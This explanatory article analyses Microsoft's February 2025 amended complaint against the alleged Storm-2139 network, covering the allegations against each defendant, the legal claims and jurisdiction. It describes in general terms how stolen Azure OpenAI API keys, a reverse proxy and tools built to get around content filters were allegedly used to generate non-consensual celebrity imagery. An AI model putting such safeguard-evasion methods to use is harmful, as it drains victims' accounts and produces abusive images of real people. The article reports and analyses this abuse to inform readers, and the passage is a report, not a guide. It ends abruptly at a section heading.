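# Microsoft's February 2025 amended complaint against the Storm-2139 defendants

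## The lawsuit before anyone was named

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit filed a proposed amended complaint in a federal court in Virginia. The unit named four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in a case it had begun ten weeks earlier against ten unidentified defendants. In its announcement that day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft described the four as central members of a network that it tracks as Storm-2139 and accuses of selling access to AI services through stolen customer credentials. Microsoft's entire account of what the defendants did consists of its allegations in a civil case.

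The DCU has no police powers and goes to court as any injured company can. Microsoft dates the unit's work to 2008 and lists its methods as civil lawsuits, technical countermeasures, partnerships, and criminal referrals, in which it gives evidence to police or prosecutors and asks them to investigate. Before the Storm-2139 case, which the unit calls FizzDogg, most of its targets were networks of infected computers, phishing operations, and spies working for governments. In a May 2025 feature, Microsoft described FizzDogg as the company's first legal case to stop people from creating harmful AI content.

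### A key that stands for a customer

Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing power and software over the internet. Its Azure OpenAI Service lets customers use OpenAI models, including the GPT language models and DALL·E, which generates images from written descriptions. The models run on Microsoft's computers, and a customer's software sends them requests and gets back text or images.

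According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), customers of the Azure OpenAI Service must meet eligibility criteria, give accurate contact details and accept a contract that forbids them to rent or lend the service to others. Microsoft charges for most Azure services by use. By default, content filters check requests and results for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm material, and a separate monitoring system looks for customers whose requests show a pattern of abuse.

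All of this depends on knowing which customer sent a request. The usual proof is an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers that the customer's software attaches to each request. (API stands for application programming interface, the channel through which programs communicate.) Microsoft's computers check that the key is valid, but a stranger who copies a valid key can use it just as the customer does, without having an account or signing a contract.

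Requests made with a stolen key count against the customer's account, and Microsoft alleges that the defendants understood and intended that their use would drain the balances of the people whose keys they held. Microsoft also stores requests and results for up to thirty days under the account they came through. When its reviewers confirm abuse, they normally email the account holder, so the victim of the theft gets the warning and can lose access if the abuse continues.

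Programmers sometimes accidentally publish code that contains keys, and thieves also steal keys from private systems during data breaches. Microsoft advises customers to check code for keys before publishing it, to replace keys regularly, and to use a different sign-in system for serious commercial use.

### The scheme Microsoft alleges

According to Microsoft, Phillip Misner, who heads the company's team for AI incidents, learned on a Friday afternoon in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team cancelled the key. More stolen keys then turned up on an anonymous message board, and the company escalated the matter. In the amended complaint, Microsoft dates the discovery only to late July, but the earliest date it gives for the defendants' conduct is 26 July, a Friday.

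The keys belonged to several customers. Microsoft did not name them in the complaint but said they included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It alleged that the misuse continued until at least September 2024 and would have gone on longer if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials.

How the defendants got the keys is less certain than some of Microsoft's publicity suggests. In a January 2025 post, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Steven Masada, the DCU's assistant general counsel, described credentials "scraped from public websites", and the May feature likewise blamed customers who had left keys exposed on a public platform. Microsoft was more careful in the complaint, where it wrote that the precise way the defendants obtained all of the keys "is unknown", although there appeared to be a pattern of systematic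 theft. It added that at least one defendant had a history on a website known for trading in breached data. The accounts could both be true if some keys came from public code and Microsoft cannot trace the others. Where they conflict, the complaint deserves more weight, because lawyers who sign a federal complaint vouch to the court that its factual claims have support or are likely to find it.

Microsoft alleges that once the group had the keys, it set up what the company calls "hacking-as-a-service". The operation had two main parts. One was a simple program that let users generate images from typed descriptions without writing code. The other was an intermediary server, known as a reverse proxy, which passed the program's requests to Microsoft under a customer's stolen credentials and sent back the results. Microsoft also alleges that the tools were designed to get around the content filters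 on Microsoft's service.

Some members then sold access to others. Microsoft sorts the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at different levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. A user could generate images on Microsoft's computers while a company in New Jersey paid for them.

Microsoft puts the output at thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The company embeds data in images made with its AI to record where they came from, and says this data helped investigators establish the origin of many of the pictures they found. It kept the images and the written prompts out of its filings and has not named the celebrities, to avoid spreading the material or exposing the people in it. That reason is sound, but withholding the images means the figure of "thousands" rests on Microsoft's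 own count.

### Why sue people without names

Microsoft had cancelled the stolen keys months before it sued, but it told the court that the defendants would likely resume once they had new ones. The company could secure its own systems without a court order, but it needed one to take over someone else's website or make a hosting company disclose who was renting a server.

A lawsuit gives access to both powers, and a plaintiff in the United States can file one before it knows whom it is suing. The complaint lists people whose names the plaintiff does not know or does not state as "John Does", and the plaintiff substitutes their real names if it learns them. Claims Journal (2025), drawing on Masada's February account, reported that Microsoft sued the ten Does to learn more about the group and to disrupt it.

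The disruption comes from seizing domains, the registered names people use to reach websites. In an interview that Microsoft (2025) published, Richard Boscovich, a former federal prosecutor who leads the DCU's litigation, argued that registering a domain is roughly like leasing property, and that the law already had precedents for taking property away from people who use it for crime. If the plaintiff can also show an emergency, the judge may act *ex parte*, after hearing only one side and without warning the other. Boscovich called this "key" because operators who receive notice will move everything elsewhere.

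Such an order can go to the companies that administer domain names, so it works even when nobody has identified the defendant. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a 2026 example, a Microsoft suit against four Does over the sale of fraudulently obtained software certificates, in which the relief included an order that a registrar bar access to a domain. The role of these companies also helps explain why Microsoft filed the Storm-2139 case in Virginia. The organisations that run the .org and .net domains are both based in Reston, Virginia, and Microsoft alleged that the scheme relied on both domains. It also alleged that the intermediary server saved copies of the images to a rented computer in the state. Microsoft cited these connections as grounds for the court's authority over defendants who might never have been to Virginia.

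A plaintiff needs separate permission to compel records when the defendants are anonymous. The two sides of a federal case must normally confer before either can demand evidence, which is impossible if one side is unidentified. A judge can waive that requirement, and the plaintiff may then subpoena outside companies, such as web hosts and email providers, for their records on an account's owner. Microsoft later credited "investigation and discovery" for its identifications. Discovery is the legal term for this compulsory exchange of evidence.

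One-sided orders have critics, whose standard example is a Microsoft case. In 2014 the company persuaded a judge to let it take over domains belonging to No-IP, a provider of free network services, without telling the provider first. Microsoft argued that criminals were using the domains to control infected computers. Just over a week later, according to the digital-rights group EFF, Microsoft conceded that No-IP had not been involved with those criminals. EFF argued that lawyers owe a court special candour when no opponent is present to contradict them. The FizzDogg seizure seems less open to that mistake, because Microsoft described its target as "instrumental to the criminal operation", not as an innocent company's service that criminals had abused. But the case was sealed and the defendants were unidentified, so nobody was there to dispute that description.

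### From the sealed filing to the public case

Microsoft filed the original complaint on 19 December 2024. The case is number 1:24-cv-02323, before Judge Michael S. Nachmanoff in the Eastern District of Virginia, according to Law360's docket page *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), which now carries a later version of the case's title. The complaint's claims ranged from computer fraud to racketeering. Microsoft filed it under seal, as Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) notes, so neither the public nor the defendants could read it.

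The court then granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure. If a federal judge issues one without notice to the other side, it expires after fourteen days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. To get one, a plaintiff must persuade the judge, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge decides this on early evidence, and granting the injunction does not establish that the defendants did what the plaintiff alleges.

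Microsoft has said that it seized a website soon after the December filing, and it had both orders by the time it named the four defendants in February. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) documents a later DCU case that shows how quickly these steps can follow one another. The company filed a sealed complaint in Florida against five Does on 10 June 2026. The next day the court sealed the case, allowed early discovery and issued a restraining order. Microsoft asked to unseal the case on 23 June, and the court issued a preliminary injunction on 7 July.

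The seizure in the Virginia case took the site away from its operators. Masada wrote that it would also allow Microsoft to gather evidence about the people behind the operation, work out how they made money and disrupt any further infrastructure it found. Microsoft had a code repository taken down from GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it did not need a seizure order for that.

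Whether the court's orders covered one website or several is harder to establish, because Microsoft has described the seizure both ways. Masada wrote of "a website" in January 2025, and the company kept to the singular in its February announcement and its May feature. But *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's running catalogue of DCU cases, refers to an order to seize "the domains" used to sell access and automate the abuse. That entry gives no number, though nearby entries for phishing operations do (240 domains in November 2024 and 338 in September 2025). In the amended complaint, Microsoft asked for an injunction over the defendants' infrastructure "including" one named domain, which suggests a single website but doesn't settle the question. Reporting based on the court filings also describes a single website. One is the better-supported number, and the catalogue's plural may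 be loose wording, but only the text of the two orders could rule out a second domain.

That court reporting appeared on Friday 10 January 2025, the day the case became public and 22 days after the sealed filing. Grande (2025) wrote in *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* that a federal judge had authorised the seizure, and Masada's post went up the same day. The complaint still contained no names. CyberScoop later reported that Microsoft had told the court it did not know who the ten defendants were or where they lived. It could point only to the websites and tools they used, and to signs that at least three of them provided the service and lived outside the United States.

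## How the four were identified and what each is accused of

By 27 February 2025, nearly seven weeks after the case became public, Microsoft was ready to name the people behind four aliases. The amended complaint credits "investigation and discovery" with identifying only one of them, Arian Yadegarnia, along with two people it does not name. Microsoft does not explain how it identified the other three, Ricky Yuen, Alan Krysiak and Phát Phùng Tấn, who appear in the list of parties.

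Microsoft's investigative tools are easier to establish than what it learned from them. In January, a spokesperson said that the court had allowed early discovery and that the seizure let Microsoft redirect the domain's traffic to a "sinkhole", a server where the DCU could study it, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. A sinkhole typically records the network addresses of computers that try to connect. Linking an address to a person usually takes subpoenaed records, which can mislead if the customer gave a false name.

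In the complaint, Microsoft does not describe the records that tied any alias to a person, and it says only that each of the four "appears to reside" in a particular place. It had reason to be careful about location. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025), Microsoft alleged in December that the three people who ran the infrastructure lived outside the United States, but by February it placed one of them in Illinois.

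### The reaction to the unsealing

The DCU was monitoring online channels that the group used. Microsoft says that after the court unsealed the case, people there speculated about who the John Does were and what might happen to them. Jessica Lyons of The Register found an example of this speculation in the court filings. On 11 January, the day after the case became public, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan discussed the real name of "Fiz".

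Microsoft reproduced two such posts in its February announcement. One poster claimed that Fiz had leaked a first name on code-sharing sites. Another linked to an online profile under a matching name, and Microsoft presented that profile as Fiz's. On their own these posts prove little, because many people share a first name and an anonymous user can link to a stranger's profile by mistake or out of malice. Microsoft may have confirmed the match from other records, but it doesn't mention doing so in the announcement or the complaint.

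Some users also "doxed" Microsoft's lawyers by publishing their names and personal information, in some cases with photographs. One user claimed to have collected the lawyers' work portraits and found their contact details in PDF documents. Microsoft warned that doxing can lead to identity theft or harassment.

The lawyers then received various emails. Microsoft says several came from suspected Storm-2139 members trying to blame other members. Lyons and The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* both suggested that the doxing may have backfired by prompting these messages. But people could have reached the lawyers without the doxing, because federal complaints include the email addresses of the lawyers who sign them.

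The sender of an email dated 11 January told the lawyers that the person they wanted was "drago", who was using and selling Azure. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes from a longer message, which Microsoft reproduced. Its sender pointed to a chat server offering Azure access for more than $100 and wrote, "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything." The sender also claimed that the operation's proxy had more than 3,500 users, and listed versions of the aliases Drago and Asakuri among the people responsible.

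Such messages are more useful as leads than as proof. Microsoft has not identified the senders, and anyone in the group it had just sued had an obvious reason to blame someone else. One of the "old guys", or a friend of theirs, would have wanted Microsoft to believe they sold nothing. Both emails blame Drago, but one person could have written both. The sender of the longer one also accuses the proxy's operators of lying about donations, which sounds like a complaint from a customer or a rival.

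Investigators could check details in the longer email by comparing the software it linked to with the traffic in Microsoft's logs, and by asking hosting companies who had paid for the servers. If those records matched the email, Microsoft could rely on them, and the sender's motive would hardly matter. A trial judge would probably refuse to accept the email itself as proof of what it asserts, since the defendants could not cross-examine an unknown writer.

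Microsoft later named Krysiak and Tấn, whose aliases the sender had supplied. The company has not said whether the email led it to them or repeated what it already knew. If the two belonged to a different group from the "old guys", as the sender said, that would complicate Microsoft's claim that the defendants formed a single enterprise.

### The allegations against each of the four

Yadegarnia, alias "Fiz", appears to live in Iran. Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia had "access to and control over" the website where users got the image-making program, the repositories that held its source code, and stolen Azure keys and other customer credentials. This is the most detailed of the allegations against the four that concern Microsoft's own service. Security Boulevard reported that Microsoft had already alleged in December that one defendant controlled the stolen keys, so Microsoft probably made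 much of this allegation before it named Yadegarnia.

Yuen, alias "cg-dot", appears to live in Hong Kong. Microsoft says Yuen had access to a version of the reverse proxy (the intermediary server) designed for Google's cloud, and to "what appear to be stolen Google API keys". Later in the complaint, Microsoft says Yuen created this version, and it cites the work as evidence that the group also targeted other AI companies.

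Microsoft accuses Yuen, jointly with others, of supplying tools to get past the protections on Microsoft's service, but it describes no individual act by Yuen that involved a Microsoft key or customer. Google is not a party to the case, and Microsoft cannot check Google's customer records to see whether a key was stolen, which may explain the word "appear".

Krysiak, alias "Drago", appears to live in the United Kingdom. Microsoft alleges that Krysiak had access to proxy domains, stolen customer credentials, and a version of the reverse proxy built for the Azure OpenAI Service and several other companies' AI services. It does not name those companies or say whose customers' credentials were stolen.

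Tấn, alias "Asakuri", appears to live in Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that Tấn had "access to and control over" the same items it lists for Krysiak, for whom it alleges only "access".

The difference between controlling a server and having access to it could matter at a trial, because the person in control decides what the server does, while a person with access may be one of many users. But Microsoft applies the distinction too inconsistently for a reader to rely on it much. It alleges only "access" for Yuen too, yet it describes the code as Yuen's own and says that Yuen created it. It also asserts that every defendant authorised, directed or assisted in the conduct, without tying this claim to particular acts.

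The complaint is also vague about who made money. Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia, Tấn, Krysiak, Doe 3 "and/or" Yuen sold the group's technology to others, which means only that at least one of the five did. The complaint gives no prices or dates of sale, and it does not identify a buyer of any particular defendant's services.

The reports by CyberScoop, The Record, Lyons and the trade publication SecurityWeek on the naming of the four include no comment from any of them. CyberScoop wrote that "some of those named" appeared to have contacted Microsoft to shift the blame. But Microsoft attributes the emails to suspected members of the network and does not say that any of the four wrote one, so the emails can't be taken as the defendants' response to the lawsuit.

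### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft opened its announcement by calling the four the "primary developers" of the malicious tools. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) also called all four "developers," and The Record used the term for six people, including the two in the United States.

A diagram further down the same announcement places each alias in one of Microsoft's three groups. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Suspects in Lawsuit Against AI Hackers* also distinguishes cg-dot, a creator, from Fiz, Drago and Asakuri, who are providers. The other creator is an unnamed person in the United States. Providers may well have written code too, since Microsoft says they adapted the tools. But if three of the four only adapted other people's tools, "primary developers" overstates their role.

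In the complaint, Microsoft puts creators and providers into one category, the infrastructure provider defendants, which consists of the four named people plus Doe 2 and Doe 3. It classes all other defendants as end users.

The individual allegations match the diagram well for Krysiak and Tấn, whom Microsoft describes as having their own versions of a shared tool, but poorly for Yadegarnia and Yuen. Yadegarnia (Fiz) allegedly controlled the source code of the image-making program, which sounds like a creator's role, but the diagram lists Fiz as a provider. Yuen (cg-dot) allegedly built a special version of an existing proxy, which is close to Microsoft's definition of a provider, but the diagram lists cg-dot as a creator. Microsoft may have evidence for these placements that it left out of the complaint, but the broader category is safer based on the allegations it did make.

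The diagram shows more people than the four. SecurityWeek counted over a dozen, with users in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Russia, Turkey and South America. The image's written description gives a different list because it contains mistakes. For example, it gives Asakuri a Chinese flag, although Microsoft places Asakuri in Vietnam in the text above it.

### Does 3 to 10

Microsoft says that Doe 3 appears to live in Austria and links this person to a website that was part of the scheme's infrastructure. It does not name Doe 3 or explain why not, but it says of the Doe defendants in general that it is uncertain of their true names and will add them when it learns them.

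The title of the amended complaint omits Doe 3, although Microsoft makes claims against Doe 3 throughout the text. It lists only the four named defendants and Does 4 to 10, and Law360's docket page also refers to Does 4 to 10. Federal rules require the title of a complaint to name all the parties, so the omission looks like a drafting error. The lawyers also dated the document February 2024 instead of February 2025.

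Does 4 to 7 are users, known in the complaint only by aliases. Microsoft accuses each of using the group's infrastructure to generate harmful content, including misogynist images and non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. It does not give a country for any of them.

Microsoft describes Does 8 to 10 as "newly discovered" users who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. It included them in the case because they allegedly gained unlawful access to its systems, though it says they did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules.

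### How many of the original ten Microsoft named

Press reports generally treated the four as newly named members of the original list of ten. Lyons wrote that Microsoft had named "four of the ten" people it was suing. Law360's *Microsoft Identifies Individuals Allegedly Involved In Unlawful AI Conduct* (2025) described them as "previously listed as anonymous defendants". The Record reported Microsoft as saying that all six people mentioned in the announcement were among the ten. In the announcement, Microsoft said only that it had identified several of the people in its diagram, which is a different list from the original ten.

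The amended complaint identifies Yadegarnia as Doe 1 of the original complaint. It also identifies Doe 2, a person in Illinois whom Microsoft has dropped from the case, and Doe 3. It does not match Yuen, Krysiak or Tấn to any of the original Does.

Accounts of the December complaint support the same conclusion. Security Boulevard reported that Microsoft was suing three people who had built the infrastructure and seven who had used it, and CyberScoop described a similar split. John Does 1, 2 and 3 account for all three builders. Microsoft now accuses Yuen, Krysiak and Tấn of providing infrastructure, so they could have been among the original ten defendants only if Microsoft had first thought they were users.

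The numbering leaves some room for that possibility. If the present Does 8 to 10 are newly discovered, they are presumably not the people Microsoft had in mind under those numbers in December. That would leave three of the original Does unaccounted for, and three of the named defendants have no earlier number in the complaint. But Microsoft stated the connection in nearly identical words for each of Does 1, 2 and 3, and it had every reason to do the same for the others if it believed they were original defendants. Microsoft therefore probably named one of the original ten and added three people to the case.

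The emails might carry different weight against different defendants. Microsoft had made allegations against Doe 1 before anyone wrote to its lawyers. It added Krysiak and Tấn after at least one anonymous sender had accused people who used their aliases, and it has not shown how much of its case against them came from other sources.

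## The seven legal claims and whom each one reaches

Yadegarnia, Krysiak and Tấn face all seven claims in the amended complaint, while Yuen faces only two. Five rest on federal statutes and the other two on Virginia common law, which judges have developed by deciding cases.

Microsoft had used some of these claims before, in a case in the same court against two Does who controlled a computer network. It relied there on computer-fraud and trademark statutes and common-law claims such as trespass, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction*. Microsoft also brought copyright and racketeering claims against Storm-2139, which offer larger awards but raise harder legal questions.

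### Computer fraud and copyright

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Microsoft sues Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn and Does 3 to 10 under the part that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and so causes damage and loss. Almost any computer connected to the internet is "protected". A company can sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year, and Microsoft says its staff and outside lawyers spent months investigating and repairing the harm.

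The CFAA fits cases of stolen credentials well. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems, Ltd. v. Berkshire Information Systems, Inc.* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed a CFAA claim to proceed against a company that had allegedly used somebody else's password to copy a competitor's web service. Microsoft also asks for punitive damages but will probably not get them under the CFAA, which limits suits based on the $5,000 loss to economic damages.

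Section 1201(a)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a technological measure, or digital lock, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Microsoft says the works in this case are its own software, including the content filters and the code that handles customers' requests, rather than the images. The lock is its system of API keys. Microsoft brings this claim against the same people as the CFAA claim.

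Section 1201(a)(2) forbids trafficking, which means making or supplying technology designed primarily for circumvention. Microsoft brings this claim against the four named defendants and Doe 3, based on the image-making program and the reverse proxy. The claim concerns tools for getting past Microsoft's own protections, but the version of the proxy that Microsoft attributes to Yuen was for Google's cloud. To win against Yuen, Microsoft would need to connect that work to the tools that others allegedly used on Azure.

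### Trademark, racketeering and common law

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, forbids a "false designation of origin", which is a use of a name or mark that is likely to confuse people about who made or approved something. Microsoft embeds data in each image to record its origin, and that data contains the company's trademark. Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn and Does 3 to 7 made or distributed harmful images carrying the mark, so that people might think the company had approved them.

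This is an awkward use of trademark law. Microsoft's own system inserted the mark, the information about which service made the image was true, and most viewers would never see it. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants' system could remove the original data, which would leave no mark to confuse anyone. But the mark could still mislead people into thinking Microsoft approved the image, even though it correctly identified the tool. Microsoft separately alleges that the images tarnished a famous mark, a claim that doesn't require proof of confusion.

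Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) in 1970 to fight organised crime, but private victims can also sue under it. A plaintiff must show that the defendants conducted the affairs of an "enterprise" through a "pattern" of crimes listed in the statute, and that this injured the plaintiff's business or property. Microsoft calls the alleged enterprise the Azure Abuse Enterprise and accuses its members of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and access device fraud (misuse of credentials such as card numbers and, on Microsoft's theory, API keys).

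Microsoft lists the infrastructure provider defendants and Does 4 to 7 as members. It still counts Doe 2, whom it has dropped from the lawsuit, but leaves out Does 8 to 10, the users who did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules.

Trespass to chattels is a common-law claim for interference with movable property, in this case computers. Microsoft says the unauthorised use burdened its machines and made it spend time and money. Tortious interference means deliberately disrupting somebody else's contract. Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew about its contracts with customers and drained the funds in those customers' accounts. It brings both claims against every remaining defendant except Yuen.

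| Claim | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn | Yuen | Doe 3 | Does 4–7 | Does 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DMCA 1201(a)(1), circumvention | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DMCA 1201(a)(2), trafficking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lanham Act | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| RICO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trespass to chattels | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
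| Tortious interference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What Microsoft could collect

Under the DMCA, a plaintiff can ask for fixed sums, known as statutory damages, instead of proving what it lost. Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. For 2,500 acts, the total would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

Microsoft uses the same figures for the trafficking claim. If a court awarded damages on both claims, the total would range from $1 million to $12.5 million, but the defendants could object that Microsoft was counting the same events twice. Microsoft does not explain how it arrived at 2,500, or how supplying a few tools amounts to 2,500 acts of trafficking.

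A successful RICO plaintiff receives three times its proven losses, plus its legal fees. Microsoft has not put a total on its losses, so the tripled amount is not yet known.

Microsoft ends its complaint with a formal request for relief. It asks the court to find that the defendants acted wilfully, issue injunctions against their conduct and infrastructure, and award actual damages and the defendants' profits. Microsoft does not mention statutory or triple damages. The numbering of the requests jumps from six to nine, so the lawyers may have deleted two items by accident.

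The gap could matter if the defendants never respond, because a federal court cannot award more in a default judgment than the plaintiff demanded. Microsoft could point out that it asks for both kinds of damages earlier in the complaint, where it "hereby demands treble damages". That probably gives the defendants enough notice, but correcting the list would be safer.

### How a Virginia court could reach people abroad

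Before a court can rule against someone who lives outside its state, the plaintiff must normally show that the person deliberately directed activity at the state and that the claims arise from that activity. Microsoft argues that the defendants targeted Virginia by using .org and .net addresses, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia, and by copying images to a server in the state.

The argument about the registries is weak. Millions of websites have addresses ending in .org or .net, and few of their owners think of Virginia when choosing one. Microsoft replies that such sophisticated operators "necessarily understood" that they would depend on services in Reston. The server is a better connection to Virginia, because Microsoft alleges that the defendants intentionally set up their system to send images there. But people who rent cloud servers may choose a location for its price or speed,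 or accept the default.

In *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers Virginia found a sufficient connection between the state and a Russian who ran music-copying websites. It relied heavily on the sites' many visitors from Virginia and the advertising income those visitors produced. Microsoft does not allege that the Storm-2139 tools had any users in Virginia.

Microsoft's alternative basis for jurisdiction is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(2), which lets a court consider a foreign defendant's contacts with the United States as a whole. The rule applies to federal claims when no state's courts would have jurisdiction over the defendant. Microsoft can therefore cite the defendants' alleged use of Microsoft's computers, Amazon's servers, the internet company Cloudflare and the registries, as well as the harm to American customers. Together, these contacts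 support jurisdiction over the four named defendants much more strongly than the Virginia contacts alone.

The rule does not itself cover the two common-law claims, although federal courts often hear such claims alongside federal claims that arise from the same facts. It also would not reach a user who lives in the United States, because that person's home state could hear the case. Microsoft gives no country for Does 4 to 7, so it may still need to rely on the Virginia contacts for some of them.

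### Whether using a stolen key is circumvention

The DMCA defines circumvention as descrambling, decrypting, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a technological measure without the copyright owner's authority. A stolen API key is still a valid credential, and courts have disagreed about whether using a valid credential without permission counts as circumvention.

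In the I.M.S. case, a New York court decided that using a valid password without permission does not circumvent an access control under the DMCA. A competitor had allegedly used a password that I.M.S. had issued to a customer. The judge accepted that a password is an access control, but wrote that "what defendant avoided and bypassed was permission", not the control itself. The judge dismissed the DMCA claim but allowed the CFAA claim to continue.

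A court in Washington, D.C. went further in *Egilman v. Keller & Heckman* (2005), holding that it made no difference how the defendant had obtained a valid login. Tushnet (2005) explained that nobody appeared to have disclosed the login, which was easy to guess. The court's reasoning would hurt Microsoft, whose case depends on the keys being stolen.

Later courts have followed the same approach. One dismissed a circumvention claim against an employee who had downloaded files with their own login after accepting a job with a competitor (internetcases, *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward*). Another dismissed a claim over a former employee's continued use of valid credentials (Midpage, *iSpot.tv, Inc. v. Nadya*).

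Microsoft's best precedent on the other side begins with a DMCA case it won in California in 2008 against a seller who had distributed a confidential 25-character software key without permission. In 2010 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on that decision in *Actuate Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation et al*, when it refused to dismiss a claim that IBM had posted another company's licence keys online. The judge reasoned that a password is essentially the same as the combination to a lock, and that using one without authority "may constitute circumvention". Tushnet had similarly asked in 2005 how a password differs from the decryption keys in earlier DVD-copying cases, where courts had found violations.

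The judge in *Actuate* also concluded that the two groups of decisions contradict each other and that circumvention means the same thing in both parts of section 1201(a). If the Virginia court agrees, a ruling on stolen keys could affect both Microsoft's circumvention and trafficking claims. The court is free to choose either side because all these decisions came from trial courts elsewhere. Asay (2024) found only a little over 200 section 1201 opinions in nearly 25 years, about sixty of them published.

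Microsoft also doesn't have to rely on the keys alone. The competitor in the I.M.S. case allegedly used the service just as a customer would, whereas Microsoft alleges that the Storm-2139 defendants also used technical means to get around its content filters. That sounds more like circumvention in the ordinary sense. But the statute covers controls on access to copyrighted works, and the filters check what people ask for after a valid key has let them in. Microsoft replies that the filters also control access, because they keep users out of certain parts of its software.

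A 2026 ruling offers Microsoft some help. Reddit sued SerpApi, which collects Google search results, and the AI company Perplexity for getting past SearchGuard, Google's protection against automated collection. The court found that Reddit had plausibly alleged circumvention by both companies, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Internetcases reports that Perplexity could be liable for using SerpApi's technology. This supports Microsoft's claims against users who relied on somebody else's tools. But the court dismissed a separate claim about measures that prevent copying after someone gains access. The case also doesn't resolve the question about stolen keys, because SearchGuard was not a password system.

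### Whether 53 days make a pattern

A RICO pattern requires at least two of the listed crimes within ten years. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the crimes must also be related and must either continue over a substantial period or threaten to continue. It added that a few weeks or months of crime with no threat of more would not qualify.

Microsoft gives exact dates for only a short period. It alleges wire fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024 (53 days) and access device fraud from 26 July to at least 18 August (23 days). It then says that electronic communications supporting the scheme continued until "at least January 2025 DATE", where "DATE" looks like a placeholder that the lawyers forgot to replace. Microsoft does not describe these later communications, and even if a court counted them, the scheme would have lasted only about six months.

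Microsoft's better argument is that the scheme threatened to continue, because by its account the misuse stopped only when the company cancelled the stolen keys. An open-ended scheme should not count as brief just because the victim responded quickly. In *H.J. Inc.* the Court also recognised that crimes can threaten to continue when they are a regular way of doing business, and Microsoft alleges that the group sold access as a service.

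The allegations about earlier crimes add less to the RICO claim. Microsoft says the defendants had engaged in "similar unlawful conduct in the past" but gives no example, and it predicts that discovery will produce evidence of conduct before and after the dates in the complaint. The continuing threat might be enough for the RICO claim to survive at an early stage, though the 53 days alone probably would not be.

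### Whether the defendants were one enterprise

In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an informal group can be a RICO enterprise even without a hierarchy or fixed roles. The group must have a common purpose, relationships among its members, and enough time to pursue that purpose.

Microsoft's account is weakest on how the defendants are connected. Microsoft alleges that the named defendants and Doe 3 each provided funding, equipment and other support, but it does not describe any particular payment or agreement between them. It says that "at least two" defendants are known associates but does not name them. Several allegedly used versions of the same proxy, but people can use the same software without knowing each other, and some may be competitors.

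One of the anonymous emails to Microsoft's lawyers makes this problem worse. According to CyberScoop, the sender claimed that the "old guys" Microsoft was suing sold nothing, and described the people behind the Azure sales as "the real enterprise unlike the other group you are looking for". Microsoft still placed Krysiak and Tấn, whose aliases appeared in the email, in the same alleged enterprise as Yadegarnia.

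If the sender was right, Microsoft might have to prove that two enterprises existed, each with its own pattern of crime. A court would also have less reason to hold one group responsible for the other's conduct. The computer fraud and trespass claims would survive because they do not require proof of an enterprise.

Apart from citing the sender's possible motive to mislead, Microsoft can reasonably reply that some members of a supply chain of creators and providers would sell nothing, and that outsiders might well see the makers and sellers as separate groups. To support this argument, Microsoft would need evidence that the makers and sellers cooperated, and did not merely use the same code.

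The RICO claim also faces a difficulty with the four users in the alleged enterprise, Does 4 to 7. Under *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), a person must take some part in operating or managing an enterprise to be liable under section 1962(c) for conducting its affairs. Microsoft says these users contributed resources, devices and skill in writing prompts, but a defence lawyer would call them customers. RICO's separate conspiracy provision, section 1962(d), can reach people who agreed to a scheme without helping to run it. Microsoft writes that the defendants "conspired", but it cites only section 1962(c).

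### The DCU's racketeering suits of 2026

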